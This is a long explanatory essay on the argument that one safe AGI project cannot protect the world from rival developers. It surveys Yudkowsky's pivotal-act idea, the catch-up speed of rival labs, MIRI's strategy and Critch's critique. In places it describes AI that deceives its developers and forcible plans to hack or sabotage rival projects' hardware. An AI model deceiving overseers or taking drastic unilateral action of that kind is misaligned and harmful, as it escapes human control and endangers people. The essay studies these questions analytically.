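# "Others will build it anyway": pivotal acts, defensive AI and the race objection

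## Why one safe AI project does not make the world safe

One developer's safety does not protect the world, because other developers can build an unsafe system. This many-developers problem is central to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. It is most serious for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly everything. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build such systems, and no single authority decides for all of them when one is safe enough to build.

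People respond to this argument in very different ways. Some researchers conclude that whoever first has a safe AGI must use it to stop everybody else. Some companies and governments conclude that they should get there first, because someone will, and they trust themselves more than their rivals. Others would use AI to make the world harder to damage. Critics reply that every competitor in a race believes "others will build it anyway", and that people who act on this belief speed the race up.

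An aligned AI reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend, and an unaligned AI does not. A developer's lead is how much time it is ahead of the next developer.

Alignment is a property of a particular trained system. Suppose a company finds in testing that its newest model deceives its operators. The company can switch off, retrain or delete that model, but doing so does not change a different model that a second company has trained. Even a perfect fix would have to reach the second company, which would then have to adopt it, and that might take more time and money than it wants to spend.

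### The argument in steps

The best-known version of the many-developers argument is in points 4 and 5 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the alignment of advanced AI for two decades.

1. The hardware is everywhere. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which companies train AI, sit in data centres and private computers around the world.
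2. The methods spread. Researchers keep improving the algorithms and keep publishing them.
3. Weaker actors therefore catch up. Groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
4. Refusing in unison only buys time. If all the powerful actors held back, the dangerous date would move, but it would still arrive unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.
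5. A harmless system stops nobody. A developer can make its AI safe by keeping it weak, but a sponge is also safe, and building a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research (his example of a rival) from destroying the world six months later.
6. So someone eventually builds an unsafe AGI, unless something prevents it, and one developer's success at alignment does not change that.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the mechanism behind the third step. It separates two effects of better algorithms and chips. The "access effect" is that more and more actors can afford a model of a given quality, and the "performance effect" is that the same spending buys a better model than before. Large investors therefore reach each new capability first, and by the time small investors reach it, the large ones have more capable models.

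If some fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, regardless of what others have, then the sixth developer to reach it is as dangerous as the first. If the harm depends on relative strength, the leaders' continuing advantage could protect everyone, since they would meet an attack with better tools than the attacker's. Yudkowsky holds the first view of sufficiently powerful AI, but steps 1 to 5 of the argument do not establish it.

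The argument also assumes that some later developers would fail at alignment. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of them would, even by a lenient standard. He would accept a powerful AGI that does its task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy will find the conclusion less alarming, but fairly easy alignment would not remove the danger, because the risks from many developers add up over many years.

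### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that each developer's fate is independent of the others'. Five developers over five years make 25 developer-years. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.60, so the chance of a catastrophe is

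1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%.

If one of the five developers became perfectly safe, which no one currently knows how to achieve, twenty risky developer-years would remain, and the total risk would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. That would remove about a sixth of the danger. If instead all five halved their yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the total would fall to about 22%. On these assumptions, a modest improvement by every developer reduces the danger far more than perfect safety at one.

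This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent. Developers train similar architectures on similar data, hire from one another and read the same papers, so a flaw in a common method could cause failures at several of them at once. In the extreme case, all five share a single flaw that has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, either at every developer that has it or at none. The five-year risk is then only about 10%. Making one developer safe would not reduce this risk, but a repair that all five adopted would remove it.

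A less extreme case is probably closer to the real situation, in which nobody knows how dangerous the common method is. Suppose it is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 4% yearly risk for each developer. The average is still 2%, but the total risk is lower. It rises if the number of developers grows, as Yudkowsky's third step implies it will.

| Assumption | Five-year risk, all developers risky | Five-year risk, one developer perfectly safe |
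|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% a year each | 40% | 33% |
| One shared flaw, 2% a year in all | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds of 0% or 4% a year each | 32% | 28% |
| Independent, 2% each, one more developer every year | 51% | 45% |

Correlated failures lower the total risk when there are many developers, because one failure is enough for disaster, but they raise it when a single developer protects one system with several safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers this second case, in which disaster happens only if every technique fails. If each technique fails with probability 0.1 and they always fail together, the probability of disaster stays at 0.1 however many techniques the developer adds.

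Assuming independence also hides how developers affect one another. A careful developer may reduce everyone's risk by publishing its safety methods, but it may also slow down and let a less careful rival catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that keeps racing. Two safety rules in the leading country, a monthly ceiling on risk and a lag on the models used for research, lower that country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's. This happens because the rules delay the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Gan's parameters describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the result shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is. It is still a serious problem for the arithmetic above, which assumes that the fifth developer's choices don't affect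 the other four.

### How closely developers follow one another

No one can directly check Yudkowsky's guess of two years and five actors, which was about the ability to destroy the world, but one can check how quickly developers match one another's ordinary AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models took the top place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

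Seven weeks is the lead of a model, and a company's lead can last longer. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the lead changed seventeen times but moved to a different company only nine times, and only three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) ever held it. OpenAI kept it from April to November 2025 as its newer models overtook its older ones. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

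A better test of the guess is to take a leading model's score and count the months until five other developers have matched it. The same data allow this:

- GPT-4 (March 2023): Anthropic matched it after nearly a year, and the fifth other developer, Alibaba, after 18 months.
- OpenAI's o1 (December 2024): Google matched it in a little over three months, and the fifth, DeepSeek, in about nine.
- GPT-5 (August 2025): Google again needed a little over three months, and the fifth, Meta, eight.

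By this measure two years was too long, and followers have been catching up faster. These figures are not a forecast for AGI, however. The fifth developer on each list is a company with very large resources, so the data show large companies catching up, but not yet small groups. Leads could also lengthen if companies stop publishing, or if the leader's AI speeds up its own research. The index covers only models for which Epoch has public results, so a company that keeps its strongest model to itself has a longer lead than the index shows.

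Weaker actors can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once people have copied the files, the developer cannot withdraw the model as it could an online service. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one rather than be statistically hard to tell apart from it. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

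Those averages are probably too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* also finds, using two separate sets of tests, that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since outside firms that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

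The lag is similar in hacking, which is closer to the dangerous abilities the argument is about. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best open-weight model of June 2026 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months as of October 2026. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Running such a model is much cheaper than training it, so this does not mean that hobbyists can build the next one.

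The gap between countries is somewhat larger. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that halts, because four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. On numbers like these, a leader that stops has somewhat more time than its lead suggests, but only about a year. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months.

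### Three kinds of answer

If the steps hold, people have three options. They can stop the developers they do not control, protect the world from what those developers build, or reach an agreement under which everyone stops together.

Ways of stopping the others range from law and export controls to sabotage. Yudkowsky's answer is the extreme case, a "pivotal act" in which the first safe AGI prevents anyone from building an unsafe one. Protection leaves the other developers free to build AI and tries to make their failures survivable, for example by securing software before attackers can use AI to break it. It relies on the hope that defenders with better AI can hold off attackers with worse AI, which the steps neither support nor rule out.

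Supporters of an agreement have to answer Yudkowsky's fourth step, that joint restraint only delays the danger. Gan's model makes this claim more precise. Two countries pause together, and each watches the other for cheating. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less and less time to respond. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, they have reason to keep it until month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Verified safety research on both sides also extends the pause, to about month 25. So the agreement only delays the danger, as Yudkowsky wrote, but governments can affect how long the delay lasts, and safety researchers could use the time.

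The many-developers argument does not settle which of these answers is right. Yudkowsky reaches the first by adding beliefs, including that people cannot defend themselves against a powerful unaligned AI and that not all the actors who matter will hold back. Someone who accepts every step on his list but rejects either belief can favour defence or a treaty instead.

Building AGI first does not by itself make the world safe from other projects, although it is the plan people most often justify by saying that others will build it anyway. A developer that wins the race with a safe system still has competitors a few months behind. It still has to stop them, protect the world from them or reach an agreement with them.

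## The pivotal act: using the first safe AI to stop all other projects

To stop every other AI project, a developer would need an overwhelming advantage over everybody else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages that would let one actor dominate the whole world. He thought a project might gain one if its AI improved too quickly for competitors to catch up. The project could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

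Even a large technological lead does not easily turn into that much power. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion led by Katja Grace (2014), one member gave the example of the United States in 1945, which alone had atomic bombs and might have used them to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have survived losing a few cities. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that very fast gains in capability could give a project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised everyone else, but saw little reason to expect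 one otherwise.

A pivotal act requires somewhat less than world domination, since the developer has to prevent other people from building an unaligned AGI but could in principle leave the rest of their affairs alone. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, sorted the ways of ending the danger into four classes: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI as its tool, and some other decisive technology. (A takeoff is AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) Most discussion of pivotal acts concerns the third class.

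### A definition that resists stretching

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that does comparably lasting harm. Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both, which left them without a word for the good events alone. Since late 2021 they have reserved it for events that secure a good long-term outcome or make one drastically more likely.

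Yudkowsky intended this as a "guarded" definition, one that people should not stretch, because he expected them to want to. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction starts offering grants for AI safety. Researchers will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars that put truck drivers out of work. When someone objects that unemployed truckers are not an existential catastrophe, the applicant replies that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. All of that is possible, but the paper would still be only one small influence among a great many.

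By the same standard, an AI that cured cancer, proved the Riemann hypothesis or made a billion dollars on the stock market would not have performed a pivotal act, because the alignment problem would be just as unsolved as before. Arbital's list of potentially pivotal events includes raising the intelligence of the best humans far above its present limit, and an AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. It lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies only as a borderline case.

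Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a dealer who deals from a deck containing a few aces until one turns up. An ace stands for a superintelligence, red if things go well and black if they go badly. The other cards stand for chess programs, trading programs and voice assistants. It doesn't matter how many of them come first, because none stops the dealer. A joker that permanently kept all aces out of the game would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

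The guard depends on the belief that small improvements rarely add up to a solution. Without that belief, the last verdict would be odd, because one percentage point is worth an enormous amount if the whole future is at stake, and eighty cards worth one point each would do as much as the card that turns 10% into 90%. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need to sort interventions qualitatively if they could put solid numbers on their effects.

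The term spread late and was used loosely. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon recalled that he only started to hear it in 2020 and that it caught on after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He complained that people were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that an act that buys six years is pivotal if some second plan would secure a good future provided that humanity survives those six years. Without a second plan, the act only postpones the danger.

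Another participant in that discussion wanted people to drop the concept. He called it a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the plant down, but most of a plant's safety doesn't come from actions like that. He expected commercial incentives to move developers some way towards alignment without any single dramatic event, but did not claim that they would be enough. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that generalisations about complex systems can't be used to predict real exceptions, and that AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes.

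Much of this disagreement depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI capabilities rise smoothly over many years, people can improve safety a little at a time, and each improvement gives them time to find the next. If an AI can go from harmless to overwhelming within a few months, small measures will take too long, and only something that works almost at once can succeed.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

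In Arbital's clearest worked example, a developer uses an AI to speed up research rather than to stop anyone. The AI can design and build molecular machines but cannot model human minds in any detail, a restriction that makes it harder for the AI to manipulate people. The developer tells it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as computer programs, which is called uploading. The device uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, producing 500,000 researcher-years of work each calendar year.

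| Calendar time | What each researcher experiences | Researcher-years from all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | a little over a year | 57 |
| One day | 27 years | about 1,370 |
| Seven weeks | about 1,340 years | about 67,000 |
| One year | 10,000 years | 500,000 |

Models have recently stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly seven weeks. A lead that short is almost useless to ordinary researchers, but the uploads could spend more than a thousand subjective years checking their work before the next competitor caught up.

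Half a million ordinary researchers would also produce 500,000 researcher-years in a year, but they would be working in parallel. A difficult theory takes a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and adding people does not speed this up much. The uploads would have centuries for unhurried, sequential work, which Yudkowsky thinks alignment research lacks.

The speed-up applies only to work that the researchers can do in their heads or on computers that run as fast as they do. A three-month wait for an ordinary training run would feel to them like 2,500 years. Suppose that solving alignment took a century of thought and two years of experiments in the outside world. The uploads would finish the thinking in under four days but would still need two years for the experiments. Whether uploading could rescue a project with a lead of a few months therefore depends on how much of alignment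 people can work out by reasoning, and researchers disagree about that.

The fifty uploads might also fail, so the act would not settle the outcome. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it would change the main factors that decide who wins and make the best strategy quite different. The other projects would still be running, so the uploads would have to find a solution and use it before somebody else launched an unaligned AGI. Some people who defend pivotal acts mainly have this route in mind, and hope it would lead to a well-aligned AI that could persuade the rest of the world to stop voluntarily. Their plan requires a developer with a sufficient lead and an AI that can already build molecular machines without harming anyone.

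### MIRI's plan, reasoned backwards from survival

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that AGI was probably closer than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* listed several reasons, including that the Go program AlphaGo had overtaken the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. The researchers did not agree on a date, and as a group they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. But if AGI came soon, few important new developers would have time to appear first, so the existing ones mattered more.

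At the end of that year, in its annual fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) set out how it thought the world could avoid disaster. It worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have to happen just before, until it reached something that people could do at the time.

| Step | What a good outcome would need | MIRI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about | This is the goal |
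| 2 | A stable period in which people can gain the knowledge to do so | Anyone who rushes to fix one idea of the best future will probably make catastrophic mistakes |
| 3 | An end to the acute risk period | People cannot make irreversible decisions well under severe time pressure |
| 4 | A technology that reduces the risk | MIRI expected that people would need one to end the acute risk period |
| 5 | AGI that carries out specific technical tasks and so develops that technology | MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job |
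| 6 | A minimal aligned AGI | Each further capability makes alignment harder |
| 7a | A well-run project with a technological lead | The project needs time to spend on safety |
| 7b | Developers who understand how their system solves problems | They must be able to state and check every assumption behind their claim that it is safe |
| 8 | Early steering towards AGI designs that people can align | Most other designs would need years of extra work |

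The acute risk period is the time in which some actor could build an unaligned AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. The pivotal act is the fourth step in this chain. An AGI does a small set of concrete engineering tasks, and the result ends the danger. MIRI wanted people, rather than the AGI, to choose humanity's future later, without the pressure of that danger.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger corrected two misreadings of the list. MIRI was working only on the eighth step, but some readers had taken all eight as its own work plan and thought it meant to build an AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well, not what it expected to happen, since even the most likely way to succeed can be very unlikely. MIRI said that no existing project met all its conditions for a well-run one.

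"Minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" refers to capability, but some had read the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as if developers could do the bare minimum of safety work and then launch. Bensinger wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it no more ability than the task requires. He thought even a system designed to be weak needed this safety work, because the plan should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the system turned out much smarter than its designers intended.

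A well-run project would need tight security, the discipline not to publish its research, and what MIRI called trustworthy command. Bensinger explained that everyone in the chain of command would have to understand how dangerous alignment failures are, and that non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders wanted to delete the code or abandon the project. The leaders would also need enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounded good to them.

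On the fourth step, MIRI said only that several plausible technologies could end the acute risk period. A reader asked which ones, and guessed uploading and human intelligence enhancement. Bensinger had already explained that some of these subjects were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. Outsiders therefore had to judge the plan without a description of its central component.

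### "Burn all GPUs" as a measure of power

The sixth point of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that developers must align an AI well enough for it to perform some very large task that stops others from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all GPUs. He does not recommend this, because tiny machines would have to find and destroy every GPU on Earth in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

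He uses the example because he believes that every real pivotal act he knows of is outside what the public will discuss calmly, and he expects that to continue. He calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the smallest act that works and therefore the right answer, and he could no longer deny proposing it.

The example is also a test for alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks how a given method could align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because they only work on systems too weak for the task or because they would stop keeping a system safe once it was strong enough.

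Yudkowsky concludes in his ninth point that a project performing a pivotal act has to run an AI that could kill everybody, and rely on having designed it not to. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which is safe only while people actively maintain its design. A spreadsheet program is safe because it cannot do much, but a machine that could burn all GPUs could also build molecular machines for other purposes, so its builders could not rely on it being too weak to do harm.

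His eleventh point is that the developer could not practise first. Today's AI systems learn from huge numbers of attempts. A program can learn Go by playing against itself millions of times, because losing a game does no harm. It would be too expensive to fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and a developer could not fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, since other people would notice the first few attempts. The developer would have to train the AI on safe, cheap tasks and hope that both its skill and its alignment carried over to a very different and dangerous one. If the alignment did not carry over, the AI might kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

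*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight alignment researchers at Google's AI company on each of Yudkowsky's points, and one of them mostly disagreed with the eleventh. That researcher thought debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, might bridge the gap if people could also inspect the systems' internal computations. Another, commenting on a related point, asked why developers should rely on good behaviour carrying over when they could train for it directly in the dangerous setting. Yudkowsky would answer that an unaligned system at a dangerous level of capability kills people during that training.

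### Is there no weak pivotal act?

All of this would matter less if a harmless AI could perform a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky's seventh point is that no such "weak pivotal act" exists. The AI would have to be so limited that it is safe whatever its goals, yet the act would have to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. The act would also have to be something people cannot already do without the AI. Yudkowsky mentions the idea of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything. That would be safe, and he thinks it would be "cool", but it would not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world. Even if it did, an open-source group might do so a year later.

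The argument rests partly on a failed search. Yudkowsky writes that nobody in his community has ever named a weak pivotal act, despite looking for one. How much this failure proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that such an act exists. If the search had a 50% chance of finding it, the failure should lower that estimate to about 18%. If the search had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The people who searched mostly belonged to one small community and thought their strongest candidates were unfit for public discussion, so outsiders have had few candidates to examine or improve.

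Another argument does not depend on the search. Preventing every AGI in the world takes a great deal of power. People cannot do it now because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. To change this, an AI must think of things that people were not close to thinking of, and an AI that can do that is too capable to be safe merely by being weak.

The last inference is the weakest, because an AI can far surpass people in one respect without being dangerous in general. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that Yudkowsky cites against people who doubted what AI could do, achieved something no human could but had no ability to deceive or overpower anyone. Large numbers of AI systems at roughly human level might also do in a month what would take people a century, without any idea beyond human reach. These examples don't show that such systems could produce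 a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky's argument does not rule it out.

The claim that people cannot do it themselves is also open to doubt. Governments are physically able to close data centres but have not agreed to do so together. If that is the obstacle, a modest AI that helped inspectors verify compliance might make an agreement possible. Several of the DeepMind researchers made similar arguments. One thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate, and another that the solution might be a piece of engineering that needed no general-purpose agent, or perhaps no AI at all. Yudkowsky would probably reply that an agreement has to bind even the actors who least want it, for as long as the danger lasts.

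Those who agreed with him attached conditions. One accepted the seventh point if a pivotal act meant a single powerful move that flips the gameboard, and another if the act had to keep any other AGI from coming into existence. As a group, the eight thought the acute risk period had to be ended but rejected the assumption that a few people would end it by acting alone. The seventh point is therefore fairly strong as a claim about what one developer's harmless AI could do in a single act, but much less secure as a claim about what many institutions could do together with the help of weak AI. Andrew Critch, who calls such a joint effort a "pivotal process", also objects that planning a pivotal act provokes rivals. Christiano suggests instead that safe AI systems could defend the world against unsafe ones.

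According to the post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, when someone suggested stopping rival projects with electromagnetic pulses, Yudkowsky called the plan unfeasible but said he would change the way he talks about pivotal acts if it turned out to work.

### After the rivals have stopped

That post is mainly about what happens when a pivotal act succeeds. It describes a scenario deliberately favourable to the plan. A group of people keeps improving a method for raising human intelligence and, as a precaution, tries each new version on only a quarter of its members. The group builds a limited AI that uploads everyone, permanently removes the threat from every competing project, and keeps the members calm and rational. If a majority votes for it, the AI will let them launch a sovereign AI that shapes the future on its own authority. A majority can also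 take away a member's vote.

After the upload, the members with the newest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. Once the others notice, they may disenfranchise the changed members. To have any influence over the sovereign AI, the changed members have to get it launched before that happens. They are also the cleverest people present and probably the most persuasive. They have a good argument for haste, since every new round of enhancement might change somebody's values and that person might hide it.

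They would naturally back an existing proposal for the sovereign AI's goal in which nobody has found a serious fault, but it may still have one. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. According to *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, one published version, which works like a parliament, gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and this went unnoticed for many years. People who are good at making an AI pursue a goal are not necessarily good at judging whether the goal is right, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may not be good at predicting how the programme will affect society.

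Ordinary voters could face the same pressure. Suppose the AI obeys any referendum that passes with a two-thirds majority, and 72% of people support a certain plan, but that share falls by one percentage point a year. In a little over five years, the supporters will no longer have enough votes to adopt it. They may decide to take a risk while they still can, even though no rival project exists.

Running people faster does not help with this, because their politics speeds up along with their research. At 10,000 times normal speed, a five-year struggle for control would take less than four and a half hours.

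The scenario is weak as a forecast, as its author acknowledges, because every added detail makes it less likely. But it shows that ending external competition does not by itself guarantee time. One possible remedy is to have the limited AI refuse any launch before a fixed date. That would remove the reason to hurry only if nobody could amend the rule, and then the people who wrote it would have made a large, irreversible decision at the very beginning. MIRI's chain has the same difficulty at its second step, because the stable period lasts only if the people in charge are willing to wait. So much therefore depends on the humility of whoever commands the winning project.

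Readers of the post disagreed about whether an act that fails to buy much time is pivotal. One said it was not. Another pointed out that creating the fifty uploaded researchers counts as pivotal although they might fail. A third remarked that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. This is a practical problem with a definition that refers to a billion years from now, because a developer would have to decide whether to act without knowing if the act qualified.

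### From an AI-enabled act to an international halt

MIRI no longer considers the plan it described in 2017 the best one available. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for something more promising. In 2023 it made policy its priority, with the main aim of an international agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors.

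Two changes of opinion led to this. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and his article was the most-read page on its website for a week. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

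Before that, MIRI had thought an international halt so hard to achieve that it had more hope of an aligned AI dealing with the spread of AGI. It now thought a halt was the more likely of the two to work, but still considered it very unlikely that policy would save humanity. Where governments would not yet agree to stop, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. One of its researchers disagreed with the new priorities and thought MIRI could contribute more in the long run through research.

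The change of strategy shows that the people who developed the idea of pivotal acts no longer expected anybody to align the AI needed to carry one out, but it does not refute the idea. They still wanted to end the acute risk period and looked to governments to do it. But a moratorium on large training runs would not stop all progress in hardware and software, so Yudkowsky's warning that joint restraint only buys time still applies.

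What people do during the halt therefore matters. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first enhance people, perhaps by uploading them, and let the smarter people solve the problem. Arbital also describes uploaded researchers, but there an AI would create them. Critics answer that uploading is many decades away, so the halt would have to last that long, and that uploaded people thinking at enormous speed could themselves cause a catastrophe. Supporters reply that an uploaded human would at least think much more like a human than a trained AI does. By Arbital's standard, a monitored halt is a borderline pivotal act, while a large enough increase in human intelligence would be a pivotal act.

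## The objection that planning a pivotal act provokes rivals

MIRI gave up its plan mainly because it no longer expected anyone to align a powerful enough AI in time. Another objection applies even if alignment goes well. Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a developer does harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals, years before it has an AI that could do so.

Critch, an AI safety researcher, was writing only about plans to stop other projects "forcibly". By this he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if they hurt nobody. For example, a developer might hack its competitors and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that find and wreck AI hardware. It might also generate media campaigns until the authorities shut its competitors down, or demonstrate a frightening ability and order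 them to stop. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would do none of this as long as they only worked on alignment, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to that kind of pivotal act.

Dozens of people had argued to Critch for forcible shutdown. Some said a company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then admitted they were exaggerating, but at least a dozen were serious. The exaggerations worried him too, because outsiders cannot tell them from plans. He was relieved that the companies he considered successful, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to support forcible shutdown.

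### What the premises leave open

Critch set out the argument he had heard like this:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the hardware of the others.

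He accepts both premises, changing only "the group allows" to "the world allows", but rejects the conclusion. The premises show that somebody has to stop dangerous projects, but they don't show that the first developer has to stop them, or that the developer has to use its AGI to do so.

A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible or worrying, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The company therefore does not have to do everything itself at the last minute with an extremely powerful AI. Critch did not want to leave the work entirely to governments and expected companies to contribute advice and infrastructure. He wrote that there were many viable options for regulating AI but did not describe them, and one reader asked him for three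 examples.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would be enough. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Regulators have ideas for banning it, and scientists have demonstrated alarming results, but the world has not banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be even harder to regulate, because its worst problems are harder to notice than a plague and companies can make far more money from AI than anyone makes from engineered viruses.

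About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for this comment, though perhaps not much. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, but they had not banned it and he did not expect them to. The same change in political mood helped turn MIRI towards policy. It is some evidence for Critch's mechanism, in which people who see what AI can do become willing to regulate it. However, Critch's argument requires regulation strong enough to stop every dangerous project, and the change in mood has not produced that.

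### How the intention does harm

Critch first argues that a company planning to attack other companies needs employees who are hostile to the rest of the world, or who at least tolerate hostility. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which become reluctant to help them. Inside the company, the feeling of "us against the world" weakens as the staff grows and turns over, and a new employee with ordinary doubts may look like someone who will betray the plan. In his second essay on the subject, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear these employees, because people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

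If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Critch expects this to lead to rash decisions. The company would be using the AI for a huge, aggressive intervention when the AI might be deceiving its developers.

Rival companies react much earlier. They learn from employees who change jobs that this company is prepared to destroy their equipment. They then want to reach AGI first, to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about alignment. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong and hurt people inside. Critch thinks that both motives make them more desperate and more willing to take risks. This would also hurt the company planning the pivotal act, because it needs enough of a lead to align its AI, and frightened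 rivals shorten that lead.

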